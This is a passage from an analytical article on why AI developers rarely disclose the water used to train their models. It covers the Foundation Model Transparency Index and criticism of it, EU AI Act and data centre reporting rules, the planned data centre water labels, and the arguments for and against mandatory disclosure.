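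But competition cannot explain every zero. DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for V3, the model from which it built its 2025 flagship, R1. Competitors could already estimate the compute from this, so a water figure would have revealed almost nothing more, but DeepSeek did not provide one. The same is true of Meta, which also published its GPU-hours.

Disclosure is also harder for developers that rent their chips, because cloud companies hold the data. But the scores are strong evidence that this is not the main reason for so little disclosure. Amazon and Google own their data centres and publish average water rates for them, yet both scored zero. Writer rented its chips and still produced an estimate. AI21 Labs used the same two cloud providers in both years, so something else must explain its change of practice. The strongest evidence is that a developer could have earned the 2025 point by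 explaining what its provider had withheld, and none did.

Legal risk is a good explanation for secrecy about training data, but a less convincing one for secrecy about water. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. IBM and Meta are large listed companies with as much to lose as most, and both published environmental figures, even though a wrong figure could lead to accusations of greenwashing and a large one could strengthen local opposition to a data centre. IBM did decline to say what it paid one data supplier, because the contract forbade it.

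The last of the usual explanations is the difficulty of internal coordination. The people who train a model know the chip-hours and the people who run the data centers know the water rate, so somebody has to combine the two. Some evidence supports this. All three developers that gave an environmental figure were among the seven that prepared their own reports, and none of the six reports that the index team prepared had one. However, Google, Amazon and OpenAI also prepared their own reports and gave no figures. Google had managed the coordination for its study of Gemini prompts, a far harder exercise, and Writer managed it with 22 people working on the model.

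Wan and colleagues conclude that differences between companies mostly reflect how much priority each gives to transparency. This fits the scores better than the other explanations, but it comes close to restating the scores. A fuller explanation is probably that developers gain very little from disclosing their water use. Few customers choose a model on that basis, so even a weak reason for withholding the figure is enough. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report to the index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

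### Criticism of the index

The best-known criticism, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), appeared within days of the first edition on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit group that builds open models. Nathan Lambert and colleagues objected that many indicators cover how a commercial product is run, such as its terms of use, and suit a company with customers better than a research project that gives its model away. They also warned that companies would learn to collect points without becoming more open. The 2023 ranking gave them some grounds for concern. Meta's Llama 2, whose training data was secret, came first with 54 points, one more than BLOOMZ, whose data researchers could examine.

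The objection about commercial products hardly applies to the environmental indicator. Training uses electricity and water whether the developer sells the model or gives it away, and an open project can report the amounts as easily as a company can. BLOOMZ scored lower here because of the separate decision to ignore its parent model.

The warning about collecting points applies much better, because the scoring does not reward taking more care. Under the old indicator, a developer could earn the point with two efficiency ratings. Under the new one, a developer can choose the lowest water rate in the literature and score as well as one that measured its own. Nobody has shown that a company did this deliberately, and Writer openly called its figure a lower bound.

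Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their search of public sources for the first edition could have missed documents scattered across the internet. They add that the material they found often bore only indirectly on an indicator, so scorers had to rely more on judgement. Missed documents probably do not account for the ten zeros of 2023, since every company had a chance to point out missing documents. Judgement was a bigger problem for this indicator. In 2024, BigCode passed and AI21 Labs failed, although both gave answers about data centres rather than water use in training. The main difference was that BigCode had named its sites and given ratings for them. Requiring an amount in 2025 removed most of that discretion.

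Wan and colleagues also recognise that a company's score depends considerably on the effort it puts into dealing with the index. That may have lowered Mistral's score, because an employee filling in the form could at least have argued that the life-cycle assessment deserved credit.

The index also gives little weight to environmental disclosure. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point, so a developer that discloses nothing about energy, carbon or water loses three points. AI21 Labs disclosed nothing about any of them in 2025 and still came third, with a score of 66.

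## What do laws and standards require, and should they require more?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy use but not its water use. A separate EU scheme collects water figures from data centres but doesn't link them to models. The public sees very little of this information, although from 2027 it should see a water grade for each large data centre.

| EU measure | Who reports | Subject | Water included? | Who sees the answers |
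|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act documentation | Developers of general-purpose models | A model | No | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Data centre reporting | Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | A site | Yes | The Commission and the site's government; the public gets totals and averages |
| Data centre labels, due by August 2027 | No extra report; the EU database generates them | A site | Yes, as a grade from A to G | Anyone |

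### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category that largely overlaps with foundation models. Its Annex XI lists what a developer must document at minimum, including the computing resources used in training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer that does not know the model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. The annex does not mention water, metals or carbon emissions. The Act exempts most open-source models from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

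A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a standard way to comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a field for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures, and one for the method used to calculate it. Only the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can see these answers. They must state a legal basis when they request the answers and must keep them confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive much of the form, but not the energy figure.

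If a cloud company or chip supplier withholds essential information, the developer may enter "N/A" and explain what kind of information it lacks. The index introduced a similar exception in 2025, but it requires a public explanation. A developer could therefore comply fully with the AI Act and still score zero on the index's energy, carbon and water questions.

The form has little on inference, where developers report how much computation a benchmark task takes, such as generating 100,000 tokens, but not how much energy. The Commission is working on this gap. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study of how to measure energy across a model's life, including its use. The study may lead to an "AI energy and emissions label", a proposed name that does not mention water.

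One provision elsewhere in the Act could cover water. It requires the Commission to ask European standards bodies for ways to reduce the "consumption of energy and of other resources" by high-risk AI systems. SDIA, an alliance that campaigns for sustainable digital infrastructure, complains that the Commission rushed out its request in May 2023, many months before legislators finished the Act.

### Data centre reports and labels

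The rules for data centres do cover water. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each site's electricity use, total water input and drinking water input, among other figures, every May for the previous calendar year. The EU database uses the total water input to calculate the site's water usage effectiveness (WUE).

This version of WUE measures withdrawal, so a site like Jean Zay, which returns half its water to the sewers, would get a rate twice as high as one based on consumption. The public national totals add up the same input figures, but the regulation confusingly labels them "total water consumption."

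The regulation's secrecy rules also fit awkwardly with its parent law, the Energy Efficiency Directive. The directive requires governments to make operators publish information on each site, including water use, except where the law protects trade secrets. But the regulation classes every site's figures in the database as commercially confidential and applies the matching exemptions in EU freedom of information law. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. A national average for one type or size of data centre appears only if at least three sites fall into that group.

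Many operators did not supply the data at first. Before the Commission adopted the labels, Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* reported that about one-third of operators had submitted complete information.

The Commission adopted the labels on 21 September 2026, and the European Parliament and Council then had two months to scrutinise them. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, a site gets an A for water at 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour or less and a G above 1.0. A second grade covers power usage effectiveness (PUE), from A at 1.15 or less to G above 1.9. The law firm Philip Lee noted that under the March draft the labels would be public and all other site data would stay confidential.

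These bands are strict enough that Amazon's worldwide average of 0.12 would just miss an A and Google's 1.15 would get a G, though individual European sites may be far from either average. In July, Microsoft lobbied for a looser scale that would give the top grade to anything below 0.3 and the bottom grade only above 2.0. On that scale, Amazon's average would get the top grade and Google's would no longer get the bottom one. CircleID found Microsoft's request in Germany's lobbying register. The company argued that climate, cooling technology and geography can affect the rate.

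The technology industry's trade association CCIA made a similar complaint after the Commission adopted the scheme. Peters (2026), in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, relays its objection that a site in Finland and one in southern Spain face the same criteria. An accompanying document will explain local conditions but will not change the grade. The objection is fair on engineering grounds, since cooling is easier in Finland. It is weaker on water use, because a scale adjusted for climate would be more lenient towards sites in hot places such as southern Spain, where water is usually scarcer.

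CCIA also warns that operators could improve their water grade by switching to cooling that uses more electricity. Suppose a site replaces evaporative cooling with dry coolers, cutting its WUE from 1.1 to 0.05 and raising its PUE from 1.2 to 1.4. Its water grade would improve from G to A, but at the American average of 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour for generating electricity, its total water use would fall only from 4.8 to 4.4 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. If its electricity depended on dams as much as Washington State's does, the total would rise from 12.5 to 13.4 litres. The PUE grade would reflect the extra electricity, but neither grade counts the water used to generate it.

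So far the EU only requires data centres to report. According to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the Commission aims to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, and a public consultation is open until 14 December 2026. The supporting study began in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the proposal is due before the study ends. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), another industry association, had already called performance standards premature and potentially harmful, partly because water use, energy efficiency and the reuse of waste heat affect one another.

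### From a site to a model

Even if every site published its annual water use, the figures would not reveal how much water a model used. Suppose a data centre uses 100 million litres a year and a training run takes 10% of its computing energy. Allocating the water in proportion to energy use gives the run 10 million litres. But if the site uses 70 million of those litres in the four hottest months, while its computing load stays level all year, the run would account for 21 million litres if it took place in those months and 4.5 million if it took place in the others. The site's annual total is not enough to determine which figure is right.

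The 10% may also be hard to establish, because an operator that rents out space may not know what its customers are computing, and a developer may spread its work over several sites. The site's report also leaves out power stations and chip factories. The data centre rules cover only sites in the EU, so if a developer trains a model in Texas and sells it in Europe, the AI Act applies to the model but the data centre rules don't apply to the site.

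The Commission is close to being able to estimate the water used to train a model in the EU. It can request the training energy through the AI Office, and it has access to every site's WUE through the data centre database. However, the *Model Documentation Form* has no field for the location of training. Adding one would let the Commission combine the energy figure with the right site's WUE, although the estimate would still rely on an annual average and the confidentiality rules would still apply.

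### The United States and company-wide reporting

In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have set up a federal study and a voluntary reporting system, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. California's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a bill requiring data centres to report their water use to their local water supplier, but not to the public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, writing that he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements without understanding the full impact on businesses and consumers.

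Some laws require large companies to report their company-wide environmental impact. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, point out that neither the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive nor California's two climate disclosure laws of 2023 require emissions figures for training individual models. A company total can show that AI is increasing water use, as Google's record total for 2025 did, but not which model used the water or which town's supply it came from.

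### Attempts at a common method

International organisations have called for better measurement for several years. The OECD's *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications* (2022) recommended common standards and more data on energy, water and other natural resources, including data for individual models. It also noted that data centres rarely separate AI from other computing, a problem that still affects site reports.

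A working group led by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, later found much the same gaps. The ITU's *Do we know how to measure AI's environmental impact?* lists poor tracking of water, too much focus on carbon, and a lack of agreed definitions and units. The agency is developing a standard for AI systems, based partly on its existing method for life-cycle assessment. A standard built on that method could cover water and metals, but the ITU describes the standard's purpose as assessing efficiency and emissions.

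ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, already have a standard for a data centre's water usage effectiveness (WUE), but setting one for a model's water use is harder. *Misinformation by Omission* lists ISO among several organisations working on AI sustainability, and warns that formal standards may take years and could differ between jurisdictions.

The AI Energy Score, a voluntary project that compares the energy different models use on standard tasks, has made more practical progress. In its text generation results, 1,000 queries took 18.9 watt-hours of GPU energy with Google's Gemma 7B and 3,426 with Cohere's Command-R Plus, about 181 times as much. Energy use also depends on the task. One version of Google's T5 model used more than six times as much energy to answer questions from a passage as to classify text.

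The score reasonably excludes water use, because it depends on where a customer later runs the model, whereas testers can compare two models' electricity use by running them on the same chips. Salesforce's *Measuring AI's Environmental Impact* extends the method to training and publishes energy and carbon estimates for a few of the company's own models. It does not estimate water use, although Salesforce already accounts for the data centre's region, which would be enough for a rough estimate.

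Raza and colleagues include water in their proposal, Data and Impact Accounting. Developers would attach a short record to each open model listing the hardware, training time, estimation method, location or carbon intensity of the electricity, and either litres of water or the site's water usage effectiveness (WUE). If nobody will supply the WUE, developers could use a regional default and mark it as lower-quality data. The proposal leaves out the supply chain, so it would not cover metals.

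Its main new feature is a field for lineage, which lists the models a developer used to build the new one. Anyone can take an open model and train it further, compress it or merge it with another. Public dashboards would add up the footprint of the whole family of models. This would have helped with a model like BLOOMZ, since most of its footprint came from its parent model.

Raza and colleagues argue that the derivatives of a popular model can together use more computing than the original, but their example does not support this. They cite 146 documented derivatives of Meta's Llama 3, each taking between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, and put the total at 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours used for the original. Even at 500 GPU-hours each, 146 derivatives would take 73,000 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original. Reaching half would take 7,700 derivatives of that size. There may well be that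 many, since most go undocumented, but for now the size of the problem is a guess, as is the paper's estimate that reporting could cut redundant computing by 15 to 50%.

### Arguments for mandatory disclosure

Local water stress is a strong argument for disclosing water use, but mostly for disclosing it by site. Raza and colleagues cite a figure of about 4,900 million litres of drinking water for Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, in 2024. At that rate, the site would take less than four hours to use as much water as IBM reported for training Granite 3.0 8B. Residents who want to know whether a data centre threatens their supply need its total water use, preferably by month, and would learn little from the footprint of one model.

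Figures for individual models are more useful to customers. *Misinformation by Omission* argues that organisations cannot consider environmental impact when they buy AI services if suppliers disclose nothing. It recommends mandatory reports broken down by model, usage and physical infrastructure, and suggests making access to public funding or stock markets conditional on compliance. It also recommends requiring location-based emissions figures, which would prevent companies from reporting zero emissions as Meta did.

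Disclosure would also help people check claims about AI, including exaggerated ones, which can harm developers as well as the public. The same paper examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. In 53 of them, journalists wrote that a query takes 3 watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a Google search. The paper traces these figures to a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI, and to a Google blog post from 2009. Only 5% of the articles included a call for transparency or caution.

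But official figures can mislead too. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt is a careful measurement, but it covers only part of the water used, and many readers will take it for the total. If a law required companies to report water use without specifying whether to include water used by power stations, it would produce figures that misleadingly looked comparable.

### Arguments against it

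The EU's confidentiality rules treat site data as commercially sensitive, and developers have similar worries about their models. *Misinformation by Omission* replies that food companies list their ingredients and healthcare providers disclose side effects, yet both industries remain competitive. The comparison with food is imperfect because an ingredients list does not give away the recipe, while a water figure published with its full calculation reveals roughly how much computing a developer used.

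Publishing ranges may be a better answer. The Code of Practice already does something like this for model size. The AI Office can obtain the exact number of parameters, while companies that build on the model get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. A public range for energy or water use would hide some of what competitors want to know and still let customers tell a small footprint from a very large one.

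Cost is a more serious concern for small developers. Raza and colleagues respond that their scheme is voluntary and accepts rough estimates. Supporters of a mandatory rule can't make the first point, but they could exempt small projects, as the EU does for small data centres. The extra work would be modest for developers covered by the AI Act because they already have to document their energy use. Developers usually lack the site's water rate, so a law would work better if it also required cloud companies to give that rate to their customers.

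Critics also argue that AI contributes too little to the problem to deserve this attention. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but reply that the share is growing quickly and that water shortages are local. This is a convincing argument for requiring disclosure from a large site in a dry area, but a weaker one for requiring a water figure for every model, since most training runs use little water compared with a data centre.

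Companies might also report inaccurate figures. Raza and colleagues argue that imperfect reporting is better than none. That is true if the developer shows how it calculated its figures, as Writer did, but otherwise readers could miss even a very large error. *Misinformation by Omission* recommends independent verification as well, which would add to the cost.

The case for requiring more is strongest for two fairly simple changes. The first is to publish water-use figures for each large data centre, which the EU already collects annually, and to make them monthly where possible. The second is to publish the energy use and location of each major training run, at least in ranges. Outsiders could then estimate the water use themselves, so the AI Act's confidential treatment of energy data is a bigger obstacle than its lack of a requirement to report water use.
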